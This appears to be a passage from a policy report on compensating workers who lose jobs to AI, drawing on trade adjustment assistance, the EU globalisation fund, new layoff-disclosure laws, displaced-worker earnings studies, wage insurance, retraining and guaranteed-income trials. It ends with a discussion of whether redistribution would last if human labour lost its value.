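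The programme then expired under the terms of its 2015 authorisation. The House of Representatives passed two larger bills that would have extended it, but neither extension became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). Since July 2022 the Labor Department has not been allowed to certify more workers, and its website states that it may not accept new petitions. A department fact sheet, *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), lists 995 petitions, covering 150,058 workers, that the department may not investigate. It also lists 1,925 Electrolux workers in Tennessee who had been certified but were still employed when the programme closed, and so received nothing from it when they lost their jobs.

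### A European fund that stopped asking about the cause

The European Union began its own version, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, in 2007. National governments, rather than workers, apply to it, and it pays part of the cost of retraining and job-search help after a large layoff. At first a government had to show that changes in world trade had caused the layoff, which normally had to involve at least 1,000 people. The EU later accepted the financial crisis as a cause too and lowered the threshold to 500. Since 2021 the fund has covered layoffs from any major restructuring, including those due to automation, and the threshold has been 200.

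The fund has offered help to roughly 170,000 workers, fewer than TAA used to certify in two years. It remained small after it dropped the causal test because it still excludes most people who lose their jobs individually or in small groups. They have to rely on their national welfare state, which in much of Europe is more generous than the American one.

| Programme | Intended cause | What applicants had to show | People reached | Outcome |
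| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US training act, 1962 | Automation | That they were out of work or underemployed | About 2 million by 1973 | Shifted to disadvantaged jobseekers, then replaced |
| TAA, 1962 | Imports, later offshoring too | That trade had cost them their jobs | More than 5 million since 1974 | Closed to new applicants in 2022 |
| European fund, 2007 | Globalisation | The cause and size of a layoff; since 2021, mainly its size | Roughly 170,000 | Still open, to any large restructuring |

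### Proving that imports ended a job

In TAA's later years, a worker who wanted help had to get through two stages. First, the layoff had to qualify. A group of workers, or their union, employer or state agency, sent a two-page petition to the Labor Department and a copy to the state's governor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2015) explains.

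An investigator then had to decide whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoff, which in law means that it was an important cause, though not necessarily the biggest one. The investigator collected data from the company, looked at trade statistics and surveyed customers. The Department of Labor's *Company Officials* page includes one form for the firm's customers and another for those customers' own customers. If a furniture maker lost sales, for example, shops that used to buy from it could report whether they now bought chairs from Vietnam.

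The department published its decision. If it certified the group, each worker could apply for benefits at a local job centre. If it refused, the workers could ask for a reconsideration and then go to court. A group of former Chevron employees, who had tested crude oil at the wellhead to decide whether the company should buy it, sued after a denial in 2000. Their case was still before the Court of International Trade in 2003 (*Former Employees of Chevron Prods. Co. v. United States Sec'y of Labor*), by which time most people would have needed another job.

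GAO estimated that 63 percent of the investigations of petitions filed in 1990 and 1991 were flawed, partly because staff were under pressure to finish. Investigations that led to approval were nearly as bad as those that led to denial. Taking more time does not solve the problem, because workers need the money straight away. In the quarter after Congress widened eligibility in 2009, petitions took an average of 153 days, which GAO calculated was nearly four times the legal limit. Approval also depended partly on which investigator was assigned. Leibenluft cites research by the economist Benjamin Hyman, who found that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry.

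### Proving that AI did

An official investigating an AI layoff would have less evidence than one investigating a layoff caused by imports. Customs officers record imports at the border, but when a company replaces its own bookkeepers with software, most of the evidence stays in its own files. TAA's customer survey would work in some cases. If a translation agency closes, its former clients can say whether they now use a chatbot. The survey would not work for the bookkeepers, because the company's customers still receive the same invoices.

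An official can start by asking whether the work is still being done. If not, weak demand is the likelier cause. If so, the official has to find out whether it went to remaining staff, a contractor or a machine, and, if it went to a machine, whether that machine counts as AI. Employers could supply software contracts and usage records, but a job loss will often have several causes.

Suppose a company employs 100 customer-service agents. Orders drop by 10 percent, a chatbot takes over a third of the remaining enquiries, and the company sends another 20 jobs to a contractor in Manila. Sixty agents lose their jobs. Counting in that order, weak demand accounts for 10 of the losses, AI for 30 and outsourcing for 20. If the chatbot is counted first, it accounts for 33 and weak demand for 7. Neither order is more correct. If the contractor needs so few people only because they use AI too, some of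 the losses from outsourcing are also due to AI. Nor can we tell from these totals which agents lost their jobs to the chatbot.

TAA avoided the last difficulty by certifying groups of workers. An AI programme could do the same and cover all sixty agents, on the ground that AI contributed importantly to the layoffs. That seems sensible, but some people who lost their jobs to weak demand would then get extra help that is unavailable to people laid off by a company that had the same drop in orders but did not use a chatbot.

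Mistakes about who lost a job to AI matter most when AI causes few of the layoffs. Suppose 1,000 people in a region lose their jobs and all apply, AI was the cause for 50, and officials judge nine cases in ten correctly. They approve 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the people they help lost their jobs for other reasons. If AI caused 500 of the losses, only a tenth of the approvals would be wrong. But the programme would then be helping half of everyone who had lost a job, so excluding the rest would save much less.

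Officials could skip individual investigations by listing eligible occupations or industries. Congress once considered certifying a whole industry for TAA after three successful petitions in 180 days. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007), GAO expected this to make more workers eligible but to be difficult to design. A list for AI would be quick to apply but would soon go out of date. If it included copy editors but not yet receptionists, it would help a copy editor whose magazine went bankrupt for unrelated reasons and exclude a receptionist replaced by a voice agent.

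### What employers report about AI

American law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has required them to mark a checkbox on the notice if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none blamed AI or automation. Even if only one company in fifty had reason to mark the box, the chance that all 160 would leave it blank would have been about 4 percent.

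Companies are much readier to mention AI outside state forms. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a consultancy that tracks job-cut announcements, attributes 142,393 American job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. That is 21 percent of all cuts (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Executives may mention AI to investors to sound modern, but their companies' lawyers have no reason to volunteer an explanation on a state form. Neither the state forms nor the Challenger count is reliable enough to decide who gets a benefit.

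A California law signed in September 2026 requires more detail. The notice must say which jobs the employer is automating, what those workers did and what type of technology will replace them. This applies if AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The law covers workplaces with at least 75 people and layoffs of at least 50 within 30 days, so a firm that replaces ten people a month does not have to report it.

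The drafts preserved in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that legislators struggled to define the cause. They also wanted employers to report when they stopped hiring for a position. One draft required this if AI was "directly and primarily" responsible, and a later one only if AI was the sole cause. The final law dropped the requirement and instead ordered a report on hiring by 2028. This omission is significant because the clearest harm so far may be to young people whom employers don't hire.

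Connecticut now requires employers to disclose whether layoffs are related to AI, and a bill in Congress from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require companies to report such layoffs to the Labor Department. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring firms with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI, as described in The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). At the end of August, its sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

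These laws may produce better statistics, but an extra benefit for workers who lose their jobs to AI would change what employers have reason to report. If taxpayers funded the benefit, employers could blame AI to help the staff they were dismissing, at little cost to themselves. If employers that use AI had to fund it, they would have a reason to deny that AI caused the job losses.

### Why Congress chose narrow programmes anyway

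TAA treated similar people very differently. A worker whose factory moved to Mexico could collect income support for up to 130 weeks while training. Someone who lost the same kind of job because the factory moved to another state generally got 26 weeks of unemployment insurance. Hornbeck (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy*, gives the usual justification, that the government owes something to people harmed by its decision to open up trade. This applies less well to AI, because no treaty introduced it. A tax code that favours machines over workers makes the government partly responsible for job losses, but from all automation, not only AI.

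The better argument for narrow programmes is that they can pass. John F. Kennedy's promise of trade assistance helped win the support of organised labour in the 1960 election. In 1973 Richard Nixon proposed to phase out Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and give everyone more generous unemployment benefits. Congress instead expanded TAA a year later, in a law that made trade deals easier to approve. Democrats won another expansion in a similar law in 2002.

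Narrow programmes can also spend more on each person. The Labor Department's fact sheet puts average spending under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) at about $13,000 per person for training and $23,000 for income support. Providing both to the additional 8.5 million unemployed people in Anthropic's 10 percent scenario would cost about $300 billion, compared with TAA's budget of $540 million in its last year. The best recent research suggests that this help raised participants' earnings, although older evaluations were much less favourable. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, therefore argues that trade assistance should be the "minimum starting point" for people who lose their jobs to AI.

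A programme that gets through Congress as part of a bargain can lose support when the bargain no longer holds. TAA depended on politicians who wanted trade deals and needed votes from those who feared them. Once trade policy had divided both parties, TAA's supporters had few ways to get it extended. By then, unions had long called it "burial insurance". An AI programme that Congress passed in return for, say, faster permits for data centres could end the same way once the data centres were running. Leibenluft warns against treating help for workers as a bargaining chip, but TAA might never have passed without the bargain.

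Denying people help may also do political harm. Leibenluft cites the political scientist Yotam Margalit, who found that in the 2004 election voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. He also found that the effect was larger where more workers had applied for TAA and been turned down. If voters react to AI in the same way, that is a reason to treat workers who lose their jobs to it as a special group, but it would be risky to promise them help and then make them prove that they qualify.

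### Leibenluft's advice for AI

Leibenluft argues that TAA put too much effort into keeping the wrong people out. Leibenluft would instead approve people quickly, with little paperwork and a fixed deadline, and accept that some of them will have lost their jobs for other reasons. People in occupations at high risk of layoffs could get help before they lose their jobs. Workers would also have more say over what kind of help they get, though not simply through a large training voucher, because poorly regulated private colleges have often served such students badly.

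Programmes like TAA suit losses that are large, lasting and concentrated in a group that officials can identify. Job losses from AI may not meet the last condition, since AI could affect many occupations at once. Leibenluft therefore thinks most help should probably be available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with any AI-specific help as a supplement. On this view, it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker who lost a job to AI far more than a low-paid worker who lost one for another reason.

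The 1974 act also provided for a TAA trust fund that would grow with imports, but the fund was never put into effect. Leibenluft suggests that a similar fund could grow with displacement and draw on taxes on those who profit most from AI. An AI-only tax would then fund a mostly general benefit. Officials would still have to decide which companies owe the tax, but laid-off workers would not have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

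Even the supplement might not need a test of what caused the job loss. Goldman Sachs' economists traced much of the lasting loss from technology to moves into less skilled work, so a government could offer longer retraining or wage insurance to anyone who has to change occupation or whose pay drops by more than a fifth. If a translator earned $60,000 at an agency that closed and now earns $40,000 in a shop, payroll records show the loss, whatever the reason for the closure.

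## Country comparisons and trials of income support

Many displaced workers never return to their old pay, so a benefit that covers a few months without work may leave most of their lost earnings uncompensated.

### How much displaced workers lose

The standard American estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), which followed Pennsylvania workers who had been at the same firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986. Those who left firms that had cut more than 30 percent of their jobs earned on average 25 percent less in the long run than they would have if they had stayed. For someone on the sample's median pay of $23,084 (in 1987 dollars), that is nearly $5,800 a year. Earnings began to fall before people left, and the losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

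The estimate covers only people who earned some wages in every calendar year. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never earned wages in Pennsylvania again. Some had retired, moved away or started a business, so counting everyone in this group as having lost all their earnings would exaggerate the harm. But leaving the group out omits people who never found another job.

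Later researchers found losses of similar size and duration in California, Connecticut and Massachusetts, so Pennsylvania's declining steel towns do not explain the result. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, using the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how fast each occupation was changing. New jobs in the old occupation require skills that displaced workers lack, which helps explain the occupational downgrading that Mei and Rindels found.

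Job loss can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvanian men's work histories to death records up to 2006. Death rates among long-serving employees were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If that increase continued, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less. Job loss had little effect on death rates among men close to retirement age.

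Firms may lay off their least healthy workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers elsewhere, and found consistent results. They accept that the early 1980s recession was unusually severe in Pennsylvania and that the average displaced American may face a smaller risk.

### Job loss in seven European countries

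Countries are hard to compare because national studies define job loss differently. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied one method to official records from seven countries. It covered workers aged 50 or under, with at least three years in the job, who lost it when a workplace with 50 or more staff cut at least 30 percent of them. It paired each one with a similar worker who had not lost a job in this way.

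| Country | Earnings after one year | Earnings after five years | Chance of having work after five years (percentage points) | Daily wage of those in work after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 | −7% |
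| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 | −17% |

Displaced workers' estimated losses are 12 percent in Denmark and 25 percent in Pennsylvania, but the difference may come from the choice of comparison group rather than the Danish welfare state. For Pennsylvania, Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at one firm throughout. Bertheau and colleagues did not require this for Denmark, and they show that adding the requirement can double the estimated loss. If it did so for Denmark, the Danish figure would be about the same as Pennsylvania's.

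Comparisons within Europe are much more reliable, and most of the gap between north and south comes from differences in whether displaced workers ever work again. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, 15 to 25 percent of workers displaced in 2010 had not returned to work five years later. Women were more likely than men to leave work permanently.

The pattern across countries is different for wages than for total earnings. Bruenig's argument for narrow pay gaps implies that a Nordic worker who changes jobs should take a small pay cut. Denmark fits, but Swedes who found work lost more in daily pay than the Portuguese did. One reason may be that the Portuguese who would have taken the worst jobs stayed out of work, so the wage figures left them out. After adjusting for this, Bertheau and colleagues find a pattern closer to the one for total earnings. There is therefore some evidence that narrow pay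 gaps protect workers, but it is weaker than the evidence that getting people back to work does.

In every country studied, much of the wage loss came from moving to an employer that pays everyone less. This accounts for 44 percent of the loss in Denmark after five years and for all of it in Portugal. Bertheau and colleagues interpret such pay differences as rents that workers had shared in at their old firm. Training can't restore the premium a worker earned at a higher-paying firm, even if it replaces an outdated skill.

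VATT, a Finnish research institute that took part in the project, said northern workers return to work more often because of active labour market policies, meaning help with job search, training and subsidised work. But seven countries are too few to separate the effect of these policies from other differences between countries such as Denmark and Spain. The Danish data also go back to 1983, while the Spanish data begin in 2007, just before a slump in which unemployment passed 25 percent. Some of Spain's poor result therefore probably reflects the lack of jobs rather than the quality of its institutions.

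The economists Ragnhild Balsvik, Sissel Jensen and Kjell Salvanes studied how Chinese imports affected workers in Norway, where pay gaps are narrow, by comparing regions that were more and less exposed to the imports between 1996 and 2007. They found no effect on wages, which central bargaining largely sets, but more low-skilled workers in exposed regions became unemployed or left the labour force. The imports explained almost 10 percent of the fall in manufacturing's share of employment, about half the effect other economists found in the United States. Because Norway's institutions kept pay from falling, workers lost jobs instead, and the state had to support them.

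### Lost earnings and lost living standards

When someone loses a job, household income can fall by a smaller percentage than the worker's earnings, because a partner may still be earning, the household pays less tax, and benefits begin. Bedük, Fasang and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance against risk?*, found that after accounting for these offsets, job loss between 1990 and 2018 reduced household income in the first year by 17 percent in Britain but by only 5 to 6 percent in Denmark, Finland and Germany.

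The Danish figures from the two studies are reasonably consistent, although the samples differ. If two partners earn the same amount and one loses 18 percent of a year's earnings, their combined earnings fall by 9 percent. Lower taxes and unemployment benefit can plausibly reduce the couple's loss to 5 or 6 percent.

These results are the most direct test of the claim in Bruenig's 2023 essay for the People's Policy Project that narrow pay gaps and universal benefits make it "mathematically difficult" for a change of job to cause a large fall in living standards. Average losses in Denmark and Finland are small. But they are just as small in Germany, which has wider pay gaps and relies more on insurance linked to past earnings. Decent unemployment insurance may matter more than the Nordic features Bruenig emphasises.

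Britain has universal health care, but its unemployment benefit is a low flat payment, and its households lost about three times as much income as German ones. If the jobseeker's allowance in Senator Wyden's draft bills were equally low, it could reach people whom insurance misses but still leave most of their loss uncovered.

Averages also can't show that large falls in income are rare. If nine families lose nothing and the tenth loses half its income, the average loss is 5 percent. Neither European study includes the United States, where losing a job often means losing health insurance, which cash-income figures leave out.

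Even in Denmark, households rely heavily on savings after a job loss. In *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023) combined records from a large bank with government data. They found that, over two years, households covered 30 percent of their lost income by cutting spending and another 50 percent by drawing down cash and bank deposits. That is a sensible way to get through two bad years, but a family whose income never recovers will eventually run out of savings and have to cut its spending further.

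### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance usually lasts 26 weeks, which is short compared with losses that last decades. Longer benefits have a known drawback, because unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits near an end, as Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis found in research cited by Dynan and colleagues. However, Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez showed that the best benefit level is higher when jobs are scarce. A person who searches harder then mostly takes a job that somebody else would have got.

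The pandemic was an unplanned test of a far more generous system. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July, made benefits last longer, and temporarily covered gig workers and the self-employed. Someone who had earned $800 a week and qualified for $400 in regular benefits received $1,000. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more than their lost wages. In later work with other colleagues, they found that the supplement greatly increased spending but only slightly slowed the return to work.

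That second finding is encouraging for expanding the existing system, but the setting was unusual. Many workplaces were closed, people feared infection, and everyone knew the supplement would end. A permanent benefit that paid more than people's old wages would surely keep more of them out of work.

The episode also showed how much unemployment insurance depends on administration. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many states' computers could not pay everybody a set percentage of their old wage. The systems also made many errors and paid many fraudulent claims. Covering gig workers permanently would be even harder, because an office would have to decide when a driver who can log in to an app at any time counts as unemployed. These weaknesses are specific to the American programme, but they would determine who got paid in the first year of an AI shock.

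### Wage insurance

The best study of wage insurance, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), finds large benefits. It compares workers on either side of 50, the minimum age for wage insurance under the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) scheme. Those just under 50 could get only training and extended unemployment benefits. Workers aged 49 and 50 are otherwise much alike, so a jump in results at 50 should come from wage insurance.

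Other rules also change at age 50, notably those for disability insurance, which can draw people out of work. Hyman and colleagues therefore measured the same jump among workers whose TAA applications had failed, and subtracted it. Altogether they followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. The gap closed after four years, by which time eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. This was a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 average for workers just below the age limit. Nearly all of the gain came from finding work sooner, as eligible workers spent almost four months less without a job over the four years.

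Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people took bad jobs because the government made up half the difference in pay, as wages in the new jobs were no lower. But eligible workers were no more likely to move to a growing industry or to another region, which supporters of wage insurance had hoped they would do. The scheme paid for itself because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

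Part of the early employment gap may arise because workers under 50, the comparison group, had to train to receive their extended benefits and were not working while they trained. Hyman and colleagues address this with a model of job search, and their results hold when they vary the generosity of unemployment benefits in the model. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), their earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may lead to similar employment and earnings in the long run. If so, the main effect of wage insurance is that older workers reach those outcomes sooner.

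Similar schemes in Canada and Germany did much less. A Canadian trial in five cities offered a random sample of workers 75 percent of their wage loss for two years, compared with 50 percent in the American scheme. The effects were modest, and few people used it, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Germany covered half the wage loss of workers aged 50 and over in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Few took part, even after researchers sent information to those eligible. Workers had to apply before starting the new job, which is easy to miss when an employer wants someone to start quickly.

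The Canadian and German results are weak evidence against wage insurance, because hardly anyone received it. They are better evidence that small administrative rules can make a good policy fail. Canada had more success with the Self-Sufficiency Project, which paid half the gap between a worker's earnings and a fixed benchmark. It raised employment and earnings about as much as the American scheme and also paid for itself.

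Wage insurance also raises a question of fairness. If two people each earn $36,000 in the same warehouse, only the one who used to earn more receives a supplement. Dynan and colleagues suggest that employed workers could fund it through contributions, so that recipients would have paid into their own insurance.

### Retraining

American training programmes have a poor reputation, and Dynan and colleagues report mixed findings for young people, disadvantaged adults and displaced workers. These findings are also easy to misread because people who enrol differ from people who don't. Someone energetic enough to start a two-year course might have done well without it, while someone else may enrol because they have no job offers.

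*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) estimates the effects of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) by comparing workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators. Cases were assigned largely by chance, so workers with a lenient investigator were more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Over ten years, those who received help earned about $50,000 more in total. They were more likely to work and had higher wages. But the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years, which Hyman attributes to technology continuing to change the skills employers wanted.

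These workers received training together with extended income support, so the study can't show how much training alone would have achieved. The fading gain is more worrying for an AI shock. If new skills lost their value within ten years when technology changed at the pace of the 1990s and 2000s, faster change might leave too few years of benefit to justify the time spent training. Short courses that people can repeat would then make more sense than a long one.

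Training for particular industries has the best record. A review by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, cited by Dynan and colleagues, examined programmes that screen applicants, teach skills for a sector with strong local demand, and help with problems such as child care. Participants' earnings rose substantially and stayed higher, mainly because they moved into better-paid jobs.

Screening helps explain the programmes' success, but it also limits what a government can expect from them. If a programme accepts 20 of 100 applicants and doubles their chances of a good job, the other 80 may still gain much less from the same course. The programmes in the review were also aimed at moving low-wage workers into better-paid jobs. A former lawyer who retrains as a radiology assistant takes a large pay cut, even though the same job would be a raise for someone who used to stack shelves. Someone also has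 to identify an industry that will still be hiring when the course ends, and Gimbel warns against that kind of forecast.

### Cash without conditions

Guaranteed income trials give people money whether or not they work. In the largest American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. In their 2024 results, the group with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and the share in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower.

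So a payment of $12,000 a year left people roughly $10,500 better off. Critics are right that the money discouraged work, but supporters can correctly point out that recipients kept seven-eighths of it as extra income. There was less support for the hope that cash would let people hold out for better jobs or retrain. The researchers found no improvement in job quality and no significant increase in education overall, though younger recipients may have studied more.

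The trial provides little evidence about displaced workers. Most recipients had not just lost a well-paid job, and $1,000 a month would replace only a small part of a programmer's salary. Three years of payments may also affect behaviour less than a lifetime guarantee would, because few people give up a career for money that will soon stop. The trial also did not raise taxes on recipients or their neighbours, as a universal basic income would.

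### What money does not replace

Sullivan and von Wachter's results give some support to the view that lost income causes all the harm of losing a job, in which case replacing the income would prevent that harm. In their Pennsylvanian data, displacement lowered long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent. Because people with lower earnings generally die younger, this loss could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run rise in deaths among displaced workers, and less stable earnings could account for another 20 to 25 percent. But part of the link between earnings and mortality may exist because ill health lowers earnings.

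Countries that replace more income should then see fewer deaths after job loss, but the evidence is mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite studies that found somewhat higher mortality after job loss in Norway, higher mortality for up to four years in Sweden, and no effect in Finland. Later research in Denmark and the Netherlands also found that job loss increased mortality. All five countries have universal health care and far better benefits than Pennsylvania did in the 1980s. Their welfare states may well reduce the added risk of death but do not eliminate it.

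Dynan and colleagues describe an experiment in a refugee camp that separated the effects of work from those of money more cleanly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues compared refugees who had paid work with others who received only cash. Work did more for psychological well-being than the money did, and two-thirds of those with work were willing to continue for a time without pay.

People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill a day, so work may be worth more to them than to a laid-off accountant with hobbies and a family. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that cash payments can fully compensate for losing a job. It is also one of the better arguments for public employment, provided the work is useful. People might not get the same benefit from the "essentially fake jobs" that Bruenig imagines, because they would know that nobody needed the work.

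Some of the value of work depends on what other people expect. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, who found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while employed people's satisfaction hardly changed. The unemployed people's days probably changed very little, but they were now doing what society expects of people their age. If joblessness became common, the shame attached to it might fade. A lower pension age could let some people go from being unemployed to being retired straight away.

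### When jobs stay scarce

Almost all this evidence comes from labour markets where most people could eventually find another job. The mass layoffs that Bertheau and colleagues studied in the seven European countries affected between 0.7 and 3.4 percent of workers in a year. An instrument may not have the same effects in a lasting shock that hits many workers.

Wage insurance is the clearest case of a policy that may help less when everyone has it than a study of a few recipients suggests. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and employers have 80 vacancies. If ten of the 100 have wage insurance, they search harder, accept lower offers and find work sooner, so a study comparing them with the other 90 finds that the insurance works. But some of the jobs they take would have gone to the others. If all 100 have wage insurance, there are still only 80 jobs unless lower wages lead employers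 to create more. The government also saves less on unemployment benefits, because people who miss out on those jobs claim benefits instead. Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost calculation does not allow for such effects. They found similar results in areas of high and low unemployment, which is reassuring for an ordinary recession but not for a permanent fall in demand for workers.

Sector-based training has the same weakness. It works by moving people into jobs that pay well, and if 50 trained applicants compete for 20 such jobs, 30 of them will have trained for months without getting one. AI could also automate the target occupation while people are still training for it.

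A shortage of jobs weakens unemployment insurance and unconditional cash less, because neither depends on employers having vacancies. Their effect on people's willingness to work also matters less when there are few jobs. But the trials can't test whether a government could keep funding the payments.

The American experience with Chinese imports gives some idea of how a lasting shock affects workers. Dynan and colleagues cite research by David Autor and others, which found that employment in the affected areas generally recovered in full. But almost all of the recovery came from people new to those labour markets, and very few of the workers who had lost their jobs were hired. A government that relied on the local employment rate would therefore have wrongly concluded that the problem was over.

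Deaths follow a similar pattern. American death rates tend to fall in recessions, possibly because people who keep their jobs have more time to look after themselves and lose little income in the long run. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that mortality rose in areas more exposed to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and stayed higher for the next 15 years, especially among working-age men. Workers in these areas had access to standard American unemployment insurance throughout, and many could apply for TAA.

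## Whether redistribution would last if human labour lost its value

Pensions, unemployment benefits and public dividends help people only while a government keeps paying them. Nearly all the evidence about these instruments comes from countries that depend on their citizens' work. If AI ended that dependence, a government might be able to afford everything Bruenig recommends but have little reason to pay for it. This is the strongest argument that existing instruments would fail, because designing benefits better would not give the government a reason to keep paying them.

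### How people could lose their bargaining power

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, summarise the argument, which they trace to Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ben Garfinkel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any sudden takeover by machines, covers the state's side of it in more detail. Combined, the steps are:

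1. Governments need ordinary people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. People can therefore bargain. They can strike, refuse orders or threaten revolt, and governments give them votes, schools and benefits partly to keep their cooperation.
3. AI and robots take over the work, so tax revenue comes from capital instead of wages. They also take over much of the policing, fighting and administration.
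4. A strike then costs the government nothing, and a revolt has little chance of success.
5. Whoever controls the state or the capital can cut benefits without losing anything, and sooner or later somebody does.

*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that redistribution could make people more vulnerable, because a government that pays everyone's income has power over everyone. A worker who offends one employer can look for another, but someone who lives on a basic income cannot get it from anyone else.

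The early history of the welfare state gives the argument some support. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) builds on a model in which an elite shares just enough income to deter revolt. Once the danger passes, the elite's promises mean little unless it has turned them into something harder to withdraw, such as the right to vote. The paper cites Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution seemed more likely. Otto von Bismarck introduced German social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he hoped to win over. But that insurance has outlasted the threat that prompted it by more than a century, which suggests that institutions can survive the loss of the bargaining power that created them.

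Trammell and Patel reject the argument, although Dynan and colleagues quote them as holding it. They point out that people can also have power through their ability to do damage, and that AI may give more people access to dangerous tools such as engineered viruses. This offers little reassurance, because a government that feared home-made viruses would be more likely to watch everyone closely than to raise their pensions. Trammell and Patel's comparison with exercise is more helpful. When machines took over heavy labour, people had to start going to the gym to stay fit. A society could likewise choose to keep power widely spread once work no longer did so as a side effect.

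### People who already live without working

Rich countries already pay large sums to people whose labour they don't need. Trammell and Ho cite the old, the disabled and the destitute, and think such transfers could continue indefinitely. Pensioners are the best example, because politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions even though they can't strike.

Workers, however, have self-interested reasons to support pensioners, children and disabled people. A 40-year-old who votes for good pensions expects to draw one, and may be glad not to have to support two parents. Children will be taxpayers one day, and anyone can become disabled. Someone who owned a fleet of robots would never expect to need a basic income, so they would not have this kind of reason to support one.

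Redistribution might last even if human labour lost its value. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, nearly every voter would have a reason to defend them, which would put recipients in a stronger position than pensioners are in now. The argument that redistribution would not last therefore works only if elections lose their force, and its claims about soldiers and officials matter more than its claims about taxes. A president who ignores an election result today needs thousands of people to go along with it. If machines did those people's jobs, hardly anyone would be in a position to refuse. Keeping people in the army, the courts and the tax office might therefore protect pensioners more than any change in pension law would.

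Trammell and Ho also describe how transfers might survive without pressure from poorer people. Rich people pay tax partly because other people's taxes fund the courts that would punish them for refusing, and that arrangement could continue when nobody works. By the same reasoning, robot owners might all keep giving to charity because each expected the others to shun anyone who stopped, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on that.

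All of this concerns nearly complete automation. If people remain essential for some goods and services, Trammell and Patel expect demand for their labour to rise sharply, and the labour share could even increase. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, wages are still 45 percent of national income. Workers in essential jobs, such as electricians, would keep their bargaining power, but they might use it only to raise their own pay and not to help people whose jobs were automated, such as accountants.

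### Countries that live on oil

The closest real examples of governments that don't need their citizens' work are "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or minerals. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that mineral-rich economies typically have low labour shares, wide wealth gaps and poor records on democratic freedom. Irwin and colleagues go further, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and Oman is one of the better counterexamples.

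*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman built public services for the whole population, while a small circle around Equatorial Guinea's president kept the oil money.

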